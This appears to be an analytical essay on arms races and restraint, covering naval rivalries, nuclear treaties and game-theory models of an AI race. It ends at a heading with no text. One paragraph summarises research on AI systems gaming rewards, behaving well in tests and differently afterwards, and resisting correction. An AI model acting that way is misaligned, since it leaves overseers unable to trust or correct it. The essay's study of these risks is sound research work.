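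In none of these races could either side have gained a lead that permanently removed its rival's ability to respond. The models' most alarming result, that no agreed limit would survive such a lead, therefore remains untested.

The repeated game fits best where restraint depended on whether the victim could retaliate, as with Italy's and Japan's use of gas. Richardson's equations account for Brazil's effect on Argentina and Chile but do worse on Germany after 1909. Over the next four years British naval spending rose by 48 percent and German spending by only 14 percent, whereas the equations assume that each country reacts to its rival at a constant rate. They cannot represent a government's decision to stop responding and spend the money on its army instead. Researchers later spent decades fitting such equations to Greek and Turkish budgets. One review found signs of a race from 1960 to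 the mid-1980s, with Greece reacting to Turkey, and judged that the method had little more to offer.

Fearon's warning that analysts can choose payoffs to suit the outcome applies to this scoring too. Observers can rarely measure in advance how much a government would mind coming second, so they may infer from Japan's departure that it had stopped valuing restraint. The estimates that ministers and admirals wrote at the time are a better guide, though some of these officials were arguing for bigger budgets.

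### Races that never began

From 1865 to 1884 Britain spent £9.5 million to £10.5 million a year on its navy, apart from a crisis in 1876–77, and France spent £6.5 million to £7.5 million. Huntington mentions these figures only in passing because his subject is the races on either side. Britain and France were old enemies, new warship designs were appearing, both countries could have paid for more, and no treaty limited their fleets. A list of arms races leaves out these two decades, although they may be the best example of restraint in the period.

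Leaving out quiet periods distorts the scoring in both directions. Warships in the 1870s were expensive, visible and slow to build, so counting those years would improve the models' record. Counting other quiet periods would give the models undeserved credit, because the governments had no wish to race and would have held back whatever the weapons cost.

Failures of restraint are also better documented than successes. Wars produce inquiries and memoirs, but when a minister decides not to ask for another battleship, the only record may be a budget like the previous year's. Likewise, decades of government debate over battleships and bombers left many records, but weapons that nobody wanted enough to build are seldom well documented.

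Studying pairs of rivals, as Gibler and colleagues did, includes some of the quiet years. But they were asking whether races lead to war, and there is much less research on what starts or prevents a race. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* is among the first systematic statistical tests of that question. It addresses why rivals race at all, since races are wasteful and rivals should prefer to settle beforehand. Its proposed explanation is that rivals are uncertain about each other and learn from the race itself. The tests supported the expectation that races are most likely when the stakes are important to both sides.

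## What mutual destruction restrained in the nuclear race, and whether AI could copy it

Neither side in the nuclear race could expect to survive a war, so the race can show what a mutual catastrophe threshold adds to the restraints on battleships, gas and drones. According to McNamara, this threshold existed in 1967. If it had been enough to stop the race, both arsenals should have levelled off soon afterwards.

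The American stockpile peaked that year, but the Soviet stockpile then more than quadrupled, to about 40,000 warheads in 1986, a net gain of more than 1,500 a year. The United States also kept building warheads, fitting several to each of its newer long-range missiles, but its total fell because it retired many short-range and air-defence weapons.

This counts against Fearon's 2011 model, in which two countries stop building once neither could win by adding more. One explanation is that the Soviet Union began far behind and wanted equality for its own sake, as Japan had in 1934. Another is that missiles with several accurate warheads revived the fear of a first strike, since one missile might destroy several of the enemy's in their silos.

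The superpowers went through four decades of hostility, including serious crises over Berlin and Cuba, without a nuclear attack. One rivalry is not enough to prove that fear of destruction was the reason, but that fear clearly did more to prevent war than to prevent the arms buildup.

Mutual destruction may also have made it safer to accept limits on building weapons. When both sides have secure second-strike forces, neither can win by hiding a few hundred missiles. In the repeated game described earlier, cutting the payoff for cheating from 5 to 3.5 makes restraint sustainable even if cheating would go undetected for fifteen rounds, up from six. The superpowers still had to find limits they could verify.

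### What satellites could count

Early talks on nuclear forces stalled over inspection. American negotiators wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but Soviet leaders regarded them as spies. In 1960, American satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union. Missile silos are large, fixed and slow to build, and by the early 1970s each country could count the other's without permission.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. One froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and capped launch tubes on submarines. The agreement provided for no inspectors, but each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

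SALT I did not limit warheads, and satellites could not show how many a missile carried. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, for a total of 1,650. The Soviet stockpile went on growing for fourteen years after SALT I. Competition had shifted to what the agreement did not limit, as it did when navies turned to cruisers after 1922.

The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, is the best evidence that mutual destruction restrained building as well as use. It allowed each country only 200 interceptors at two sites, and in 1974 they cut this to 100 at one site. By signing it, both governments agreed to leave their cities exposed, five years after McNamara failed to persuade Kosygin that defences were dangerous. But the weapon they gave up was expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack, so fear of upsetting the balance was only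 part of the reason. The United States withdrew in 2002.

### Inspections that showed enough and no more

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Satellites could not reliably count these missiles because trucks carried them.

American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect almost anywhere at short notice. When the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1987, American officials began to worry about what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories and bases. The two sides settled for narrower rules, which let inspectors visit declared sites a limited number of times a year and watch the gates of one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

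The total ban made these narrow inspections adequate. Inspectors enforcing a ceiling have to count a country's missiles, but under a ban any missile they find is a violation. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* likewise finds that nuclear agreements generally covered little, often a single type of weapon, but that each side could check compliance well.

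Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. The two countries could destroy each other throughout the dispute, but that did not save the treaty.

### After New START

New START, in force from February 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and eighteen inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

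Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that would include China. By August the two governments were not discussing a replacement. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

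Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. China has always refused three-way talks on reductions, on the ground that it has far fewer warheads than either of the other two.

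The United States, Russia and China are all renewing their nuclear forces. The Quincy Institute puts the American programme at $1.7 trillion over thirty years and describes Russia and China as already expanding. Their leaders can agree that nobody should fight a nuclear war and still have no agreement on how many weapons to build.

A separate idea is to limit the use of AI in nuclear forces. Eight days before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. After meeting Xi, Trump said they agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

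### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) go further and propose a form of deterrence for AI itself. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They credit mutual destruction with restraining the nuclear arms race and describe a counterpart, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

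A state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state. Rival states would see that prospect as a threat to their survival, so they would watch each other's AI projects and disable any that came too close to superintelligence. Knowing this, no state would try to gain sole control. Hendrycks and his colleagues think this situation will arise by default and that governments should work to make it stable.

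MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish a state after it attacks, whereas under MAIM rivals would act before the dangerous system exists. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM would therefore have to restrain states from building dangerous systems. Mutual destruction did badly at restraining building in the nuclear race, so the precedent for MAIM's success is weaker than the analogy implies.

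Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear retaliation dependable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear line, a visible threat, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. On the other three, they doubt that the means of retaliation would survive, that retaliation would work, and that everyone would keep control of the technology. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the sabotage, so some of these features are irrelevant. MAIM still depends on rivals seeing the project, on a credible threat, and on sabotage not growing into a war.

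### Seeing the project

Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest case that rivals could not see each other's AI progress well enough to deter each other, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and they would have to watch many laboratories. Spying that reveals how close a rival is to superintelligence may also reveal how to catch up, so the rival will resist it.

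Arnold concludes that a government could easily miss a real bid for dominance or mistake ordinary work for one. The second error could be serious. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is making a real bid, and that intelligence agencies would notice a real bid 80 percent of the time and report one 10 percent of the time when there was none. Only about 30 percent of their alarms would then be genuine. If sabotage always worked, acting on an alarm would still look worthwhile to any government that thought being dominated was at least 3.4 times as bad as the consequences of an attack. A government that believes superintelligence is decisive would therefore attack even though the alarm was probably false.

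Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are difficult to hide. They would set the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They say most projections place superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave rivals time to react. They add that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

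The reply is convincing about buildings but less so about what happens inside them. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy lead, thinks outward signs alone are unlikely to show whether a data centre is doing authorised work (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, 2025). Satellites had the same limitation in 1972, when they could count silos but not warheads. The superpowers could tolerate that uncertainty because extra warheads did not threaten either side's survival, whereas MAIM assumes that hidden progress in AI would.

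### Making the threat credible

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project risks reprisal. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Most governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and attacking a data centre as an outrage, which makes a threat of sabotage harder to believe.

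Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies and military hackers already have the job of preparing to disrupt a rival's technology, so the means of carrying out the threat will exist whatever diplomats think of it.

Another objection is that the threat may be too weak to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and sees a 20 percent chance of escaping sabotage. If it would lose only the project, trying is worth 20 and stopping is worth nothing. To deter it, rivals would have to add a further loss of at least 25, because an 80 percent chance of losing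 25 cancels the expected gain of 20. That further loss would have to come from sanctions, wider attacks or the risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to stop a project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money protecting itself, which slows its research. If rivals tie their strongest threats to fully automated research, the state also has a reason to choose safer methods. MAIM would then discourage corner-cutting, which the nuclear threshold hardly affected. But the same threats also give states a reason to finish quickly and in secret, which would encourage corner-cutting.

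### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

Nuclear deterrence works if nobody has to carry out the threat. Under MAIM, states may have to carry out their threats repeatedly, and each act of sabotage could provoke retaliation. If AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, states could rely only on the threat of missile strikes, a situation *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

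Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger of escalation but attribute it to the race. They argue that fear of a rival's superintelligence would tempt states to attack even without MAIM, and that MAIM would give them agreed steps to follow. Governments would discuss which projects they could not tolerate, start with mild interference, and avoid protecting their own projects in ways that looked like preparation for dominance. They could add inspections later.

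This is a good reason to prefer MAIM to unplanned attacks, but governments have other choices. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient and develop counters to its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could withstand a period of rapid change without attacking anyone.

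These proposals draw on opposite parts of McNamara's doctrine. Frelinger and Mueller would protect AI projects like second-strike forces, while MAIM would leave them exposed like cities, so that rivals can credibly threaten them. No government can do both with the same data centres, and the companies that own them are unlikely to agree to leave them exposed.

### Whether winning an AI race could end nuclear deterrence

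MAIM assumes that a lead in AI could be decisive, and Hendrycks and Khoja say such a lead might undermine nuclear deterrence. Fearon disputes this in his chapter of the RAND collection edited for Perry World House. A state could escape nuclear retaliation only with a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them, and he thinks advanced AI is unlikely to provide either.

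A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Intelligence cannot replace missing information, so no system could reliably estimate its chance of success. A defender can make the task harder with decoys and random movements. A perfect defence faces worse problems, because an enemy can add missiles, change their paths or deliver weapons by other means.

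If Fearon is right, mutual vulnerability limits what a state can gain by winning an AI race. His example is North Korea, which has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy but is secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. He writes that a confrontation between nuclear powers resembles an auction more than a wrestling match, since the outcome depends on which side will run the greater risk. A richer state with better drones could still lose to one that cared more about the outcome.

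In the earlier models, agreed limits failed when a lead could permanently remove the rival's ability to respond. If Fearon is right, such a lead is unlikely between the United States and China. The case for MAIM is also much weaker, because a state that can still retaliate has less reason to sabotage its rival's laboratories.

His conclusion has limits, most of which he acknowledges. AI could help a state seize territory its rival cared less about, and it could weaken existing nuclear forces enough to set off another buildup. It could also help small groups make biological or chemical weapons, which worries him more than war between major powers. He offers no considered view on AI systems that threaten people without being directed to. A loss of control could ruin the winner of the race even if no rival attacked.

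Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues raises another difficulty, that leaders act on what they believe about AI. A government convinced that its rival was about to gain an insurmountable lead might attack even if no such lead were possible. Mueller mentions that Japan chose a disastrous war in 1941 because the alternative looked worse. Britain's reaction in 1909 to false expectations about German shipyards is a milder case.

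Mueller thinks such an attack is unlikely. China's leaders might prefer to let American companies take the lead and then copy them. Major wars are also the easiest to deter, because the damage they would do is obvious. He worries more about small, deniable attacks, which are difficult to punish and can escalate. He advises the leading state to protect its AI industry, talk to its rival, and avoid exaggerating what AI will do for its military power. Avoiding exaggeration may be the hardest, because American companies influence what people expect of AI more than their government does, and high expectations attract investors.

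MAIM conflicts with Mueller's advice here. A threat to risk war over an AI project is credible only if the government making it believes that superintelligence would be decisive. But a government that believes this also has the strongest reason to build superintelligence first. Nuclear deterrence avoided this problem because leaders feared the use of the weapons, and the more firmly they believed in the weapons' power, the less willing they were to fire them.

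## Models of an AI race in which both sides can lose

A country that won an AI race and then lost control of its AI would suffer the same disaster as its rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) is the basis for later models of this danger. In its model, each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus care, builds the first AI, and the chance of a disaster is one minus that team's care. Suppose skill also ranges from 0 to 1, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each choose a care level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams think a rival's success would be only half as bad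 as a disaster, they take full care and the risk disappears. But if two teams that consider the outcomes equally bad learn their own skill, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent.

### How a loss of control could ruin the winner

If an AI system powerful enough to defeat a rival's armed forces stopped obeying its developers, their own country would be as exposed as the rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how this could happen in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they don't learn from this why a system behaves that way. It may learn to get the reward in a way nobody intended, or behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable system with the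 wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. Rendall and colleagues cite recent incidents in which AI systems knowingly broke rules, and evidence that leading models can often tell when they are being tested.

Researchers disagree about how likely a much worse outcome is. In a 2023 survey cited in the same article, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. No test could safely show where AI's mutual catastrophe threshold lies, because the test itself might cross it. Governments can only estimate the danger, and in the models their estimates largely determine whether they race.

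### Racing at a shared cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse by non-experts and war.

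Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 4.4 − c |
| Accelerate | 7.6 − c | 6 − c |

A country whose rival holds back gains 1.6 by accelerating but takes on an expected loss of c from the added risk of losing control. If c is 1, accelerating is worth 6.6 instead of 6, so both countries accelerate and end up with 5 each, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, accelerating against a cautious rival is worth only 4.6, so mutual restraint becomes stable and the game is a coordination game. The game switches where c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 in this example. If a country counted a loss of control as a loss of 100, ten times the prize, an added 1.6 percent chance of it would be enough to reach that point.

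Mutual racing remains stable however large c becomes. Once one country has accelerated, both countries suffer c either way, and the other is 1.6 better off if it accelerates too. A large c therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Under the payoffs in the table, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than 1.6/c, which is 80 percent when c is 2, 40 percent when c is 4 and 10 percent when c is 16.

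If Fearon is right that a lead in AI would not end nuclear deterrence, coming second is less bad, and with B = 8 the switch falls to 0.4. It also falls to 0.4 if B stays at 2 but neglecting safety hardly speeds up the work (x = 0.45).

The least realistic assumption may be that a second reckless country adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues mention changing this in later work. If one accelerating country lowers everyone's payoff by 3 and two lower it by 5, a country facing a racing rival gets 1.4 by holding back and 1 by joining in. Restraint then becomes the best choice whatever the rival does.

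### Many rounds, and why cheating has to be visible

AI develops step by step, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. In each round AGI fails to appear with probability p, and the countries meanwhile collect interim returns from weaker AI. Let H be what a country earns per round when both hold back, and F what it earns by accelerating alone. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when

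[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < H − F

With c = 1 and p = 0.9, which means a 10% chance that AGI arrives in any round, the payoff per round from steady development has to be at least 0.07 higher than from accelerating. With p = 0.5, a 50% chance, it has to be at least 0.6 higher. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint is easier when AGI seems far off.

This is true when steady development earns more in the meantime, but a government could easily believe that accelerating earns more. In that case, if c is 3, restraint holds against an extra return of up to 1.4 per round when p is 0.5, but only 0.16 when p is 0.9, because a more distant catastrophe does less to offset the profits of racing today.

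Abraham and colleagues then add the threat from the repeated game described earlier, under which restraint ends for good if one country cheats. If interim returns are equal, a country that cheats unnoticed for n rounds gains 1.6 × (1 − pⁿ), because 1 − pⁿ is the chance that AGI arrives before anyone notices. It must subtract the cost c, which it would have avoided by holding back.

With c = 1, restraint survives nine rounds of hidden cheating if p is 0.9, four if p is 0.8 and one if p is 0.5. If nobody ever noticed, cheating would be worth the full 1.6 and restraint would fail. Detection can therefore sustain an agreement in the range of c where a single game would be a prisoner's dilemma, but cheating must be detected sooner as AGI gets closer. In the coordination range, verification is instead useful for reassurance.

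### Pausing even if the rival races

In the RAND model, no cost is high enough to make a country hold back alone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that a high enough cost can. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

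In their model, a country that pauses takes full care (s = 1) and a country that races takes less (s = 0.85). The first to build superintelligence causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s, so a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of ruining both countries. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm from a catastrophe if one happens, unlike the RAND model's c, which countries incur whenever one of them accelerates. σ measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, a slight lead in capability almost determines who wins.

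Let b = (1 − s)/σ, and let L be a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The country should pause in reply to a pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−b)) × L − 1

and in reply to a race if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^b − 1) × L − 1

With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and equal rivals, b is 1.5 and L is 0.5. Pausing becomes the best reply to a pausing rival once C reaches about 1.6, and to a racing rival only once C reaches about 8.9. (The match with the RAND model's 1.6 is a coincidence, since the scales differ.) The second threshold is much higher because pausing alone cuts a country's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent, since the racing rival will probably win.

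Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes. In Preemption, both countries race. Trust is a coordination game. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Which of them occurs depends on C and on how far ahead the frontrunner is. With W and σ as before, the formulas give these ranges of C:

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
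|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A lead makes it easier for the frontrunner to pause, because it will probably win anyway. This gives some support to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a lead that it could later use for safety. But a lead also makes the laggard harder to restrain. When two countries are equal, each will answer a pause with a pause once C reaches 1.6, but a laggard with only a 12 percent chance of winning will not do so until C reaches 3.6.

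The thresholds also depend on the other numbers, as this table shows for equal rivals:

| Change | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| None (W = 1, s = 0.85, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winning matters less (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing is less dangerous and less of a shortcut (s = 0.95) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Uncertainty about the technology lowers the second threshold most. If shortcuts have little effect on who wins, a country gives up less by being careful.

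Two of the model's assumptions are questionable. The first is the 15 percent risk, which comes from surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which at least 38 percent put the chance of disasters of this size at 10 percent or higher. Those researchers were judging advanced AI in general, but the model's figure should cover only the extra risk from racing. The second is that a pausing country's AI is perfectly safe.

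Also, one country still wins when both pause, and with W = 1 the loser gets nothing. The "moratorium" in the formulas is therefore closer to a slow race with full precautions than to a ban under which nobody builds superintelligence. A real ban might be more attractive, because neither country would have to accept defeat.

### Rivals who disagree about the danger

The models usually assume that both countries know the cost of a catastrophe, but rivals may disagree about it. Suppose that in the RAND model one country thinks c is 3 and the other thinks it is 1. The second will accelerate whatever the first does. The first knows this, so it accelerates too, because its payoff is 3 if it accelerates and 1.4 if it holds back. Both countries race, even though the first believes the race is a serious mistake.

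The model of Roussel and colleagues gives a similar result. If equal rivals put C at 5 and 1, both race, and the more worried country would pause alone only if it put C at about 8.9 or higher. In most cases, then, the less worried government decides the outcome. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that, among projects in general, the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

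Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising. They point to a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but little evidence of how much advantage a government would give up to avoid the danger, which is what C measures. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who means that puts W close to 1 and gives no sign of a large C.

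Disagreement also makes diplomacy harder. A worried government cannot easily tell whether a rival's warnings about AI are sincere or meant to slow it down. As with Palmerston's fortresses, a step that requires sacrifice, such as delaying a valuable system, would be better evidence of sincerity than a speech.

### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating even on the assumptions of people who favour one. They say racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments know it. From these two assumptions they derive three dangers. First, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, a danger also discussed in the debate over deterrence by sabotage. Second, only a very sudden leap could put one country ahead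 of its rivals' AI as well as their armed forces, and such a leap would leave the least time to learn how to control the system. Third, the few people controlling the superintelligence could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A country should then hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, so they say verification could be far from perfect and still suffice.

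That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the country would need 50 percent confidence that its rival would hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman believe the three dangers keep this payoff low, so their argument depends on how well they establish those dangers.

They give their own example of a state that races despite the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control. It therefore builds. An agreement would change this decision only if it reduced the chance of China building to below 10 percent. They think this is achievable because, like Hendrycks and Khoja, they expect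 data centres to reveal such a project, though they accept that training spread over many sites could change this.

None of this would persuade a government that accepts the military argument but trusts its engineers, because it would see a decisive advantage and a small risk. The writer Hunter Ash adds that nuclear deterrence depends on a country being able to build weapons without firing them, and that AI lacks this feature. Those who fear superintelligence believe that making it is the same act as firing it, so a country that held back would have no way to retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

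*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post that quotes Ash at length, gives a lower threshold. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of doom exceeds the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from doom. That threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad.

This formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, and the post presents that as an answer to Ash. But the worse losing is, the more a country must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of doom and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71 percent sure. Ash's fear of losing does not turn the game into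 a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes the safer outcome harder to reach.

Timing also favours racing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma because domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a later one. In its formula, a country's security depends only on capability, rising with the country's own and falling with its rival's. Because the formula leaves out loss of control, the model's assumptions guarantee that racing is the better choice.

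The RAND model does include the shared cost, so it can be used to test the point about delay. If a country puts c at 3 but discounts the future by 10 percent a year, a catastrophe six years after the race ends counts for only 1.59 today, just below the switching point of 1.6, so the country races.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear only after he adds accumulating risks that threaten both countries. In his models, as in the others, a shared danger can make restraint rational, but none of them can predict whether governments will see the danger in time.

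### Companies that could slow down together

A company or government can take safety shortcuts many times before anything goes wrong. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models this with a game in which the unsafe choice earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does, so a player who looks only one round ahead has no reason to choose safety. But the chance of losing everything builds up with repeated unsafe choices. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 each before accounting for their accumulated risk, so they do worse than the safe pair only if that risk exceeds about 13 percent.

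In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a fraction g of the companies' top speed. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can race, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises. Each company's progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

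If the disaster rate is constant above the threshold, only racing is stable when the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only pacing when it is above (1 − g)α. In between, both are stable. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the disaster rate is 0.7:

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
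| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pacing |

The same danger can therefore lead to any of the three results, depending on how fast safety research moves. Faster safety research reduces what a company gives up by staying within the threshold. Governments could encourage restraint by speeding it up, without persuading anyone that the danger is greater than they think, but only if safety research can move at a large fraction of the companies' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster hurts companies only through lost profits. Companies that also cared about the harm to everybody else would find pacing easier to sustain.

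Pacing is harder when companies can hide their progress. They usually have stronger models than the ones they have released, so a company that races in private can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if rivals see a new model soon enough. With g at 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the longest tolerable delay is about three times as long when the disaster rate is 0.9 as when it is 0.7. Above the upper cutoff, pacing lasts however long the delay is.

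In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals raises the risk. Their teams choose a level of care only once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can respond only by cutting its own precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can keep responding to what they see, so the prospect of discovery gives each a reason to hold back. Openness about internal models is therefore more likely to help if companies have already agreed on a pace and can punish a breach. Without such an agreement, news that a rival has nearly caught up could make both companies less careful.

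## Whether frontier AI competition is more like warships, drones or nuclear weapons

The predictions of AI race models depend on how bad it would be to come second, how likely a disaster is and how quickly a rival would notice cheating. Analysts often estimate these factors by comparing AI with an earlier technology, but they disagree about which one to use, and some think any comparison with weapons is a mistake.

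### The case against calling it an arms race

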